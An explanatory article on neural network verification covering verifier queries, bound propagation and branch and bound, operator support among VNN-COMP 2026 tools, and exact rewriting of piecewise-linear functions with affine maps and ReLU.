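# Rewriting neural network verification problems with matrix multiplication, vector addition and ReLU

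## What does a neural network verifier decide, and what form must the question take?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in a given set or to find an input on which it does not. It reasons about the whole set at once, whereas testing runs the network on a finite sample, and even a large sample leaves out nearly all possible inputs. Researchers have applied verifiers to image classifiers, aircraft collision avoidance, drone controllers and models of power grids.

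Most verifiers support only some of the operations in modern networks, and they accept questions in only one narrow form. Nearly all of them support matrix multiplication, vector addition and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Users can often rewrite an unsupported network or question using these three operations.

### A network as a graph of operations

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats a network as a graph in which each node performs one operation on real numbers and passes the result along. In the book's smallest example, one node computes $2x+1$ and the next computes $\max(0,\cdot)$, so the graph computes $\max(0, 2x+1)$.

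The node that computes $2x+1$ is an affine map. In general, an affine map sends a vector $x$ to $Wx+b$, where $W$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ is a fixed vector. Fully connected and convolutional layers both have this form. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. The node that computes $\max(0,\cdot)$ is a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. ReLU acts on each entry of a vector separately. A typical layer is an affine map followed by a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and a plain feedforward network is a chain of such layers.

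Any network built from affine maps and ReLUs computes a piecewise-linear function, meaning that its domain splits into finitely many polyhedra (sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities) and the function is affine on each. Networks with some other layers are also piecewise linear. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, include max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of its input, and point out that batch normalisation and dropout preserve piecewise linearity once training is over. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves, so they are not piecewise linear.

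A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand. Let

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2,\qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2,\qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

At the input $(0.5, -0.25)$ the affine map gives $z_1 = 0.25$ and $z_2 = 0.75$. Both are positive, ReLU leaves them alone, and the output is $1$. Elsewhere one or both ReLUs return zero, and the formula for $y$ changes accordingly. With both inputs restricted to the interval from $-1$ to $1$, the four pieces are these:

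| Sign of $z_1$ | Sign of $z_2$ | Formula for $y$ | Largest $y$ in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ge 0$ | $\ge 0$ | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| $\ge 0$ | $\le 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| $\le 0$ | $\ge 0$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| $\le 0$ | $\le 0$ | $0$ | 0 |

So the output never exceeds 2 on this square.

### The standard query

One problem given to a verifier is a query. In the standard form it consists of a network $N$, a box $B$ and some linear inequalities on the outputs. A box gives each input its own lower and upper limit. If $Y$ is the set of outputs that satisfy the inequalities, the question is whether

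$$x \in B \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) \in Y$$

holds for every $x$. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the problem this way in their survey, with somewhat more general input sets.

For the small network, take $B$ to be the square $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$ and require $y < 2.5$. The table shows that this requirement holds. The requirement $y < 1.5$ would fail, because the input $(1, 0)$ gives $y = 2$.

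The most common query in research is local robustness. Given an image $x_0$ that the network classifies correctly, the verifier decides whether the output for the correct class stays above the output for each other class when every pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$. The allowed images form a box around $x_0$, and each of these comparisons is one linear inequality on the outputs.

A verifier may report that the property holds, or it may return a counterexample, which is an input in the box whose output breaks the requirement. Some methods stop with "unknown" because their bounds were too loose to decide, and a run can also hit its time limit. Verifiers look for a counterexample, so the usual label "unsat" (no input satisfies the description of a violation) means that the property holds, and "sat" means that it fails.

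Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but there is no comparably quick way to check a claimed proof. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, bases its rules on this difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct answer earned 10 points, whether it was a proof or a counterexample, a wrong answer lost 150, and an unknown, a timeout or a crash scored zero. When tools disagreed, the tool that claimed a violation had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers ran through the network.

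A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if it decides every query it accepts, given enough time. Neither property implies the other. For example, a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but not complete. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, is unsound by design. It samples the network, searches around the extreme outputs, and may report "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its author describes those answers as high-confidence but unsound.

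Soundness in this sense is a property of the algorithm, and the code that implements it can still be unsound. On the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools. Not all of these were false proofs. Agate had by far the most, 955, and its author reports a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

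### How verifiers reach an answer

The cheapest technique is interval arithmetic, which pushes a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network, layer by layer. For an affine map $Wx+b$ with $x$ between $l$ and $u$, let $W^+$ be the matrix that keeps the positive entries of $W$ and $W^-$ the one that keeps the negative entries, with zeros elsewhere. The result then lies between

$$W^+ l + W^- u + b \quad\text{and}\quad W^+ u + W^- l + b.$$

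In the small example, this puts $z_1$ and $z_2$ between $-2$ and $2$. After ReLU, each lies between $0$ and $2$, so $y$ lies between $0$ and $4$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove $y < 2.5$. For $y$ to reach $4$, both ReLUs would have to output $2$ at the same time, which would require $x_1 = 2$, an input outside the box.

Unstable neurons make verification difficult. A neuron here means one ReLU and its input, and it is unstable if that input can be either positive or negative over the input set. A ReLU whose input is never negative returns it unchanged, and one whose input is never positive returns zero. Both cases are affine, so a verifier can treat them exactly. In the example, both neurons are unstable.

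For an unstable neuron, verifiers commonly replace the ReLU with linear bounds, known as a linear relaxation. If the input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the output $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ satisfies

$$h \ge 0,\qquad h \ge z,\qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

With $z$ on the horizontal axis and $h$ on the vertical axis, the points that satisfy all three conditions form a triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. The graph of ReLU forms its two lower sides. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains this graph, but it is still an over-approximation because it includes points that ReLU never produces. The error is largest at $z=0$, where the upper side is at $h=-ul/(u-l)$ and ReLU is zero. Bunel and colleagues trace this relaxation to Planet, an early verifier by Ehlers, and show that it is tighter than the one in Reluplex, another early verifier, which had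 only $h \le u$ as its upper limit.

With $l=-2$ and $u=2$ the upper line becomes $h \le z/2 + 1$. Adding the two neurons gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1-x_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The bound improves from 4 to 3 because it is kept as an expression in the original inputs, which lets $x_2$ cancel. CROWN, a widely used method, does this for deep networks. It bounds each unstable ReLU by one line from above and one from below, then works backwards from the output until only the network's inputs remain (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line is $\lambda z$, where any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is valid. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent.

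These techniques are called bound propagation. On its own, bound propagation is sound but incomplete. In the example, it can now prove $y < 3.5$, but it still returns "unknown" for $y < 2.5$, even though that property is true.

Case splitting closes the gap. Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of $z_1$:

- If $z_1 \le 0$, the first ReLU returns zero. The triangle on the second gives $y \le (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$, which is at most 2 on the box. This case is finished.
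- If $z_1 \ge 0$, the first ReLU returns $x_1 + x_2$, and the triangle on the second gives $y \le 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$. At $(1,1)$ this is still 3, so the verifier has to split again, on the sign of $z_2$. Where $z_2 \ge 0$ the output is exactly $2x_1$, and where $z_2 \le 0$ it is exactly $x_1 + x_2$. Neither exceeds 2.

The three finished cases cover the whole box, so together they prove $y < 2.5$. The two neurons have four sign combinations, but the bound for $z_1 \le 0$ was tight enough to settle two of them at once. On a larger network, whether the search ends in reasonable time depends on how often one bound settles several combinations.

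The general procedure is branch and bound. The verifier splits the query into cases, bounds the output in each, discards every case whose bound rules out a violation, and splits the rest further. It stops if it finds a real counterexample. A split can fix the sign of an unstable neuron or cut the input box into smaller boxes. Cutting the box tends to suit networks with few inputs. When a branch has fixed the sign of every unstable neuron, the network is affine there, and a linear program (the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints) settles that case exactly, which makes the method complete. With $k$ unstable neurons, there may be up to $2^k$ such cases.

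A verifier can also hand the case analysis to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming allows some variables in a linear problem to take only whole values, and each unstable ReLU gets a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1. The encoding that Bunel and colleagues take from Tjeng and Tedrake reads

$$h \ge 0,\qquad h \ge z,\qquad h \le u\,\delta,\qquad h \le z - l\,(1-\delta).$$

Setting $\delta = 0$ forces $h = 0$ and allows only $z \le 0$, while setting $\delta = 1$ forces $h = z$ and allows only $z \ge 0$. If $\delta$ may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the inequalities gives back the triangle.

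As Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The strongest tools need little computation for each case and run many cases in parallel. Ladner and colleagues report that the best performers of 2026 were again programs that combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

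### The two files that make up a query

In practice a query usually consists of two files. One contains the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores a network as a graph of named operators. The small example needs three nodes: a `Gemm` (matrix multiplication with an added constant vector), a `Relu` and another `Gemm`. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) counted 193 operators in ONNX. The ONNX specification defines a network used for prediction as a stateless function, except for random-number generation, so the same input should always give the same output. Verification relies on this because a statement about $N(x)$ makes sense only if $x$ determines the result.

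The box and the output condition come in VNN-LIB, a text format whose principles Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet*, set out. In its original version, variables that begin with X stand for the entries of the network's input and variables that begin with Y for the entries of its output. The assertions for the small example are

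```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0  1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1  1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0  2.5))
```

The last line is the opposite of what the user wants to prove. In the competition, a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so the property holds if no input fits the description and fails if one does.

The ACAS Xu networks are a more realistic example and recur throughout the literature. They issue turn advisories to an aircraft to prevent collisions. Each of the 45 networks has five inputs that describe the encounter, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs, the smallest of which determines the advisory. With about 13,000 parameters each, the networks are tiny by modern standards, but 300 neurons allow $2^{300}$ sign patterns. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The standard benchmark has ten properties. Four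 apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 queries. In 2026 each query had a time limit of 116 seconds.

Albarghouthi puts one such requirement in plain words: if another aircraft approaches from the left, the network should turn its own aircraft to the right. To make a query of it, someone first has to decide which ranges of the five inputs count as "approaches from the left". That gives the box. The output for a particular right turn, say `Y_4`, must then be smaller than each of the other four. A counterexample needs only one of these comparisons to fail, so the file contains an "or":

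```
(assert (or (<= Y_0 Y_4) (<= Y_1 Y_4)
            (<= Y_2 Y_4) (<= Y_3 Y_4)))
```

Alberti and colleagues describe the format as limited to conjunctions of linear constraints, but the competition accepts disjunctions of conjunctions for both inputs and outputs. The difference may be partly one of viewpoint, because the negation of a conjunction is a disjunction.

### Two specifications that do not fit

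Suppose an engineer wants a different guarantee from ACAS Xu: if the intruder is closer and nothing else about the encounter changes, the output for a given turn must never rise. (Smaller outputs are preferred, so this means that a nearer intruder never makes the turn less attractive.) Write $x$ and $x'$ for two encounters that differ only in the first input, the distance. For output $k$ the requirement is

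$$x'_1 \le x_1 \;\Rightarrow\; N(x')_k \le N(x)_k .$$

Original VNN-LIB cannot express this property. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the original format assumes one network with one input and one output, so it has X variables for $x$ but none for $x'$. Local robustness, which also seems to compare two runs, has only one unknown input because the reference image is fixed and its label is known in advance. Here both encounters vary. Even if all ten numbers had names, "$x'_1$ is at most $x_1$" would not describe a box, because it relates two inputs to each other.

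Version 2.0 of the format, which Matthew Daggitt announced on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025, lets a query refer to several networks or to several runs of one network, though the verifier must still be able to analyse such a query. According to Roy and colleagues, users previously merged the network copies into a single ONNX file.

In other cases, the verifier can handle the question but not the network. One competition benchmark uses VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The property to verify is that small changes to chosen pixels do not alter the label, which can be expressed as an ordinary box with linear inequalities. But VGGNet-16 contains max-pooling layers, and Bright, one of the 2026 entrants, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, even though max pooling is piecewise linear like the networks Bright accepts. Bright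 did not enter that benchmark, and the network's size might have defeated it even without the max-pooling layers.

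## Which operations do existing verifiers support?

Verifiers vary widely in the operations they support, and Bright is among those that support the fewest. Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, and five of the teams reported entering every benchmark, including those with transformers and networks that use sigmoids, sines and cosines. But entering a benchmark only requires a tool to load the network, which is much easier than analysing it.

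### Reading an operation and analysing it

To support an operator natively, a verifier must be able to read it from the ONNX file into its own graph and then work out something about the resulting node, such as bounds, a set of possible values or a list of linear cases. The library auto_LiRPA, the basis of the competition's winner α,β-CROWN, has separate code for these two steps. According to its documentation page *Custom Operators*, a user who adds an operator must write a "symbolic" method, so that the library recognises the operator in ONNX, and a class that computes its bounds. With only the symbolic method, the library could read the network but could not bound its output.

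SobolBox, the sampling tool, is an extreme case because it runs the network as a black box. It works with any operation it can execute, but it doesn't analyse any of them. NNV, a toolbox from Vanderbilt University, analyses many kinds of layer, but it also has a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV's list of entries therefore doesn't prove native support.

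Marabou is an older solver based on case splitting. Plain Marabou doesn't support Concat, the ONNX operator that joins arrays end to end, but its Python wrapper does. Concatenation involves no arithmetic, so the limitation is presumably in a file reader rather than the solver.

The table below gives the operations that developers list for their tools, with the tools in order of their 2026 ranking. Marabou is last because it did not take part that year. It was also absent in 2025, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools.

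| Tool | Operations its developers list | Gaps in native analysis | Entered in 2026, of 30 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Convolution, max and average pooling, residual connections, recurrent layers, transformers; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions | Any operator without a bound class | All |
| Vibecheck | No list, but entries include transformers | Not stated | All |
| PyRAT | Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent layers, transformers; ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor | Not stated | All |
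| NeuralSAT | No list, but entries include transformers | Not stated | All 24 in the regular track |
| NNV | Feedforward, convolutional, segmentation, recurrent and graph networks | Some answers on large networks are only probabilistic | All 24 in the regular track |
| CORA | No list, but entries include sigmoids | Not stated | 19 |
| Bright | Fully connected and convolutional layers; ReLU | Everything else | 11 |
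| nnenum | All linear layers that ONNX Runtime supports, some residual connections; ReLU | Not stated | 12 |
| SobolBox | None | Runs every network without analysing it | 11 |
| Agate | "Most common ONNX operators" | Operations whose output shape depends on the input | 17 |
| Marabou | No current list; 12 ONNX operations in 2021 | Concat, except through the Python wrapper | None |

The remaining three entrants were n2v, a Python successor to NNV, ACT, and SuperSimple, which relies on auto_LiRPA for its bounds.

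Some of the lists of operations are incomplete. nnenum's includes only linear layers and ReLU, but its team also entered VGGNet-16, which has max-pooling layers. The last column is also approximate, because it follows the teams' own lists of benchmarks, which do not always match the competition's tally. For example, CORA's team lists 19 benchmarks, but the competition counts 13.

All the entrants take networks in ONNX, but they differ more in which conditions they support. In 2026 every regular-track benchmark came in both versions of VNN-LIB, and four of the six extended benchmarks came only in version 2.0. When a tool did not support a construct in a 2.0 file, it used the 1.0 file instead. SobolBox reads only version 1.0, and Agate's parser did not accept strict inequalities. PyRAT's developers extended their tool to support version 2.0's multiple inputs and multiple networks.

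### What case splitting requires

A solver that works by case splitting needs every operation to break up into finitely many cases, each described by linear equations and inequalities. ReLU has two. A max-pooling window over $x_1,\dots,x_4$ has four, one for each entry that could be the largest. In case $i$ the solver works with

$$y = x_i,\qquad x_i \ge x_j \ \text{ for every } j.$$

Absolute value has two cases, and clipping a number to a fixed interval has three. The floor function, which rounds down to a whole number, has one case per integer, so the number of cases is finite on a bounded range but grows with its width.

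Sigmoid is not piecewise linear, so it has no such description. Neither does the product $xy$ of two unknowns, which is linear in $x$ if $y$ is fixed but not linear in $x$ and $y$ together.

Solvers of this type differ mostly in how they avoid checking every case. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, NeuralSAT borrows a technique from programs that decide logical formulas. When NeuralSAT finds an impossible combination of neuron signs, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it. Marabou 2.0 measures the total amount by which a candidate solution violates the ReLU equations and tries to reduce it to zero.

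A verifier that supports an operation is not necessarily complete for networks that use it. PyRAT accepts sigmoid and softmax, but Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 its developers claimed completeness only for ReLU-based networks.

### What bound propagation requires

For each operation, a bound-propagation tool needs a formula, called an abstract transformer, that turns bounds on the inputs into valid bounds on the output. Someone has to prove that the formula is correct, but the operation does not have to be split into linear cases.

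PReLU is a good example, because it differs from ReLU in only one respect. It returns $z$ for positive inputs and $az$ for negative ones, where training sets the slope $a$. Suppose $0 \le a \le 1$ and the input lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$. The graph then bends upwards, so the straight line between its endpoints lies above it, and

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{PReLU}(z) \;\le\; al + \frac{u-al}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad a \le \lambda \le 1.$$

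With $a=0$ this is the ReLU triangle. If training produces a slope above 1, the graph bends downwards, so the line between the endpoints becomes the lower bound and the lines $\lambda z$ with $1 \le \lambda \le a$ become the upper bounds. A verifier that implements only the first formula would be unsound for some networks, and tests on other networks would not reveal the error.

Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024), in *ConstraintFlow*, explain that developers prove a whole tool sound by proving each transformer sound. They usually do this with pen and paper, while the code can run to thousands of lines. ConstraintFlow is a small programming language for writing transformers. The rules of DeepPoly, a method closely related to CROWN, take 13 lines, and a general-purpose logic solver then checks each rule. The rule for max pooling has a separate branch for windows in which one entry is certain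 to be the largest, and this branch outputs that entry.

In the other windows, bounds are still easy to find. If $x_1$ lies between 0 and 3 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, then $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is at least $x_1$, at least $x_2$ and at most 3. These bounds are valid but loose, and a tool's developers must decide how much effort to spend on tighter ones. So two tools that both support max pooling can differ a good deal in what they can prove.

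Sigmoid and tanh also have valid linear bounds, so bound-propagation tools can handle smooth functions that exact case splitting can't. If the bounds are too loose, the tool can split the range of the function's input. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* describes GenBaB, the α,β-CROWN component that does this using a precomputed table of good points to split at. GenBaB supports sigmoid, tanh, sine and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), as well as multiplication inside recurrent networks and vision transformers.

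### Why the common core is affine maps and ReLU

Affine maps cause no loss in any of these methods. For a case-splitting solver, $y = Wx+b$ is just a set of linear equations. For a tool that keeps linear bounds, it is a substitution. CORA and PyRAT keep a zonotope, a set of the form

$$\{\,c+\alpha_1 g_1+\dots+\alpha_k g_k \;:\; -1\le\alpha_i\le 1\,\},$$

where $c$ is the centre and the vectors $g_i$ give the directions in which the set extends. An affine map sends the centre to $Wc+b$ and each $g_i$ to $Wg_i$, and the result is exactly another zonotope. nnenum and NNV use star sets, in which the $\alpha_i$ may satisfy any linear inequalities, and the same calculation works for them.

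A network made only of affine maps is itself an affine map, so verifiers need to support at least one nonlinear operation. ReLU is the simplest choice, with two linear pieces, and most of the networks in this research contain it. SoundnessBench, a benchmark for catching unsound verifiers, uses fully connected layers, two-dimensional convolution, ReLU, and reshaping because mainstream tools widely support them.

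The competition's overview of 25 benchmarks supports this, since at least 14 of them have no nonlinear operation except ReLU. This helps Bright, which entered 11 benchmarks and decided 2,048 instances. NNV entered more than twice as many benchmarks and decided slightly fewer instances, 1,991.

Like convolution, average pooling is an affine map with a particular pattern of weights. Take an input with four entries. A convolution with the filter $(a,b)$ and an average pooling over neighbouring pairs multiply it by

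$$\begin{pmatrix} a&b&0&0\\ 0&a&b&0\\ 0&0&a&b \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\ 0&0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A verifier that handles matrix multiplication can in principle handle convolution, because a convolution can be written as multiplication by a matrix. For large images, this matrix is impractical. VGGNet-16 has 150,528 inputs, and its first convolution has about 3.2 million outputs, so the full matrix would have nearly half a trillion entries, almost all of them zero. Tools therefore tend to implement convolution separately, as auto_LiRPA does.

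Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer. At prediction time its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are constants left over from training, and so are the learned numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$. With a small constant $c$ that prevents division by zero, the layer computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta \;=\; s\,x+(\beta-s\mu),\qquad s=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}.$$

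Batch normalisation is an affine map at prediction time, when its mean and variance are fixed. During training it is not affine, because it computes them from the current batch. Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, computes them from the current input even at prediction time, so it divides by a quantity that depends on the input. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark replaces layer normalisation with batch normalisation.

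Support for matrix multiplication also requires one of the two matrices to be constant. A transformer's attention layers multiply matrices that both depend on the input, which again produces products of two unknowns. ONNX uses the same `MatMul` operator in both cases, so a tool that lists `MatMul` as supported may or may not be able to analyse attention.

The way a network's layers are connected can be an obstacle even when the arithmetic is easy. A residual connection adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Addition is affine, but a program written for a chain of layers has no place to store the earlier value, and nnenum's developers added partial support for residual connections only in 2026. The networks in the TLLVerifyBench benchmark naturally have several parallel paths, but many tools accept only fully connected chains. The benchmark therefore stacks the paths into one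 chain, which produces weight matrices that are mostly zeros.

### Operator counts, then and now

*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) counts the ONNX operations that verifiers support. The DNNV program translates a verification problem into the format of the user's chosen verifier, and it covered thirteen verifiers.

| Program | ONNX operations in 2021 |
|---|---|
| DNNV | 31 |
| ERAN | 22 |
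| nnenum | 15 |
| Marabou | 12 |
| VeriNet | 12 |

The ERAN toolkit contains DeepPoly, and VeriNet is another bound-propagation tool. DNNV could read and translate 31 operations, but it leaves the analysis to the verifiers.

At that time, input formats were often an obstacle before operator support mattered. Only seven of the thirteen verifiers accepted ONNX, and each supported only a subset of it. The others used their own formats, and Reluplex and Neurify had the properties written into their source code. Shriver and colleagues report that DNNV's simplifications and translations raised the share of existing benchmarks that verifiers could support from 30% to 74%. One simplification folds batch normalisation into the preceding layer, which allowed Neurify and Marabou to handle networks with batch normalisation.

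The tool descriptions from 2025 and 2026 list kinds of layers and functions but don't count operators, so they provide no newer figures directly comparable to these. The closest reference point is the total of 193 ONNX operators that Alberti and colleagues give. ERAN's 22 would be about 11% of that total, and Marabou's 12 about 6%.

Those percentages make support look worse than it is. ONNX includes operators that a collision-avoidance network will never need, such as those for text strings. Counting operators also gives the same weight to `Reshape`, which only rearranges numbers, and to `Softmax`, which needs carefully proved bounds. CAISAR, the platform of Alberti and colleagues, reads a subset of ONNX and passes queries to nine verification tools. The chosen verifier may be unable to analyse an operator that CAISAR can read.

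### How far general-graph tools reduce the need for rewriting

The main change since 2021 is that the strongest tools are no longer limited to a particular kind of network. auto_LiRPA takes any computation written in PyTorch, a common library for building networks, and treats it as a graph. It combines the rules for bounding each node, much as PyTorch combines derivatives to compute gradients. If every node already has a rule, the user does not have to derive anything for a new architecture. The tool handles residual connections and parallel paths like any other part of the graph.

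Users of α,β-CROWN or PyRAT therefore have much less reason to rewrite layers, because both tools accept networks with max pooling or a sigmoid unchanged. Users of Bright still have to rewrite these layers, as does anyone who wants to check a result with another tool that supports fewer operations.

New rules may also be getting easier to write. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It came second in the competition, deciding 3,108 instances to α,β-CROWN's 3,164, and is not on the list of tools with incorrect results. This is good evidence that the code is reliable, but a few thousand instances can't prove that every bound rule is sound.

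Existing verifiers still lack rules for some operations. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) wanted to verify a network that reconstructs images from noisy radio signals. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, they report that current verifiers do not support PReLU and that α-CROWN has no native support for transposed convolution, a layer that enlarges an image by spreading each value over a patch of the output.

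For PReLU, they derived new linear bounds like those above, because replacing it with ReLU would have lowered image quality by about 2 decibels. They replaced each transposed convolution with simple enlargement followed by an ordinary convolution and retrained the decoder, which lowered image quality by at most 0.35 decibels.

Both gaps are smaller than they sound. After training, PReLU is a leaky ReLU, which has a fixed slope for negative inputs. One of the benchmarks that the α,β-CROWN team entered contains leaky ReLU, so the problem may be more that the operator's name is unsupported than that its arithmetic is. Transposed convolution is affine, so one large fixed matrix could have reproduced it exactly. Le and colleagues' substitution is practical, but the certificate applies to the retrained decoder, not the original.

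Competition results probably understate how often such gaps occur, because people adapt their networks before submitting them. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark, for example, concerns the stability of a drone controller. Its developers trained a small ReLU network to approximate the drone's equations of motion, which kept trigonometric functions out of the problem.

NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, includes learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree in which a first network chooses the second network to run. The benchmark's developers describe this switch as inconvenient to verify or unsupported, so they trained one larger network to replace the tree. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the original tree.

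## Why can piecewise-linear functions be built from matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU?

Exact rewriting, unlike retraining or fitting a substitute, leaves the output unchanged at every input, so a proof about the new version also holds for the original. Every continuous piecewise-linear function can be rewritten exactly using matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU, and for the most common ones the rewrite fits on a single line.

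### The basic identities

ReLU compares one number with zero, so applying it to $a-b$ compares two numbers $a$ and $b$. Their maximum is $b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ equals $a-b$ when $a$ is larger and zero otherwise. Their minimum is $a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$.

| Function | Written with ReLU |
|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$ | $b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ |
| $\min(a,b)$ | $a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ |
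| Absolute value of $a$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$ |
| Clipping $x$ to $[0,1]$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ |
| Leaky ReLU with slope $\alpha$ for negative inputs | $\alpha x+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ |

Checking cases confirms each row of the table. For clipping, both ReLUs output 0 when $x<0$. When $0\le x\le 1$, the first outputs $x$ and the second outputs 0. When $x>1$, their difference is $x-(x-1)=1$. Leaky ReLU gives $\alpha x+(1-\alpha)x=x$ for positive $x$ and $\alpha x$ for negative $x$. All operations in the table other than ReLU are affine.

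Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, use identities of this kind to express specifications as small hand-built networks. To move a point into a box, they take the minimum of each coordinate and its upper limit, and the maximum with its lower limit. Written out, that puts one ReLU inside another. The formula

$$l+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-l)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-u)$$

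also clips $x$ to the interval from $l$ to $u$, but its two ReLUs sit side by side in one layer.

### One variable: one ReLU per breakpoint

Clipping and leaky ReLU are special cases of a general formula. Let $f$ be a continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable. Suppose its slope changes at the breakpoints $t_1<\dots<t_k$, its slopes from left to right are $m_0,\dots,m_k$, and its leftmost piece is $m_0x+c$. Then

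$$f(x)=m_0x+c+\sum_{i=1}^{k}(m_i-m_{i-1})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-t_i).$$

To the left of $t_1$, every ReLU is zero, so the formula gives the leftmost piece. When $x$ passes $t_i$, the term $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-t_i)$ becomes positive and changes the slope from $m_{i-1}$ to $m_i$. Both sides of the formula are continuous, agree to the left of $t_1$ and have the same slope on every later piece, so they are equal everywhere.

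Take a function that is zero up to $x=0$, rises to 2 at $x=1$, falls back to zero at $x=3$ and stays there. Its slopes are $0,2,-1,0$, and the formula gives

$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3).$$

At $x=2$ this is $4-3+0=1$, and at $x=5$ it is $10-12+2=0$, as it should be.

A single layer needs at least one ReLU per breakpoint, because each ReLU of an affine function of $x$ bends only once, but several layers can use fewer. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function $T(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying $T$ to its own output gives two peaks, each half as wide, and every further application doubles the number of peaks. Applying $T$ ten times takes 20 ReLUs and produces 1,024 linear pieces. A single layer would need 1,023 ReLUs for the same function. Telgarsky used sawtooth functions like these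 in *Benefits of Depth in Neural Networks* (2016).

### Several variables: a maximum of minima

With two or more variables, adding up single ReLUs is no longer enough. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$ bends along the whole line $w\cdot x+b=0$, and by the same amount everywhere on it. If several ReLUs share a line, their bends add up to another bend of constant size. But $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$ bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin. It bends along the vertical axis below the origin, where 0 and $x_1$ tie for the largest value, and not along the same axis above it, where $x_2$ is larger than both. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) uses this difference between lines and half-lines to show that one hidden layer cannot represent certain functions. (A hidden layer is one round of ReLUs between two affine maps.) Nesting the ReLUs solves the problem here:

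$$\max(0,x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\bigr).$$

Nested maxima and minima are in fact enough for every continuous piecewise-linear function. Let $f$ be such a function on $\mathbb{R}^n$, or on a convex region such as a box, and let $g_1,\dots,g_k$ be the different affine functions that appear as its pieces. Then there are finitely many sets of indices $S_1,\dots,S_m$ with

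$$f(x)=\max_{1\le j\le m}\;\min_{i\in S_j}\;g_i(x)\qquad\text{for every }x.$$

Sergei Ovchinnikov proved this theorem in *Max-min representation of piecewise linear functions* (2002). Tarela and Martínez had published a closely related result in 1999.

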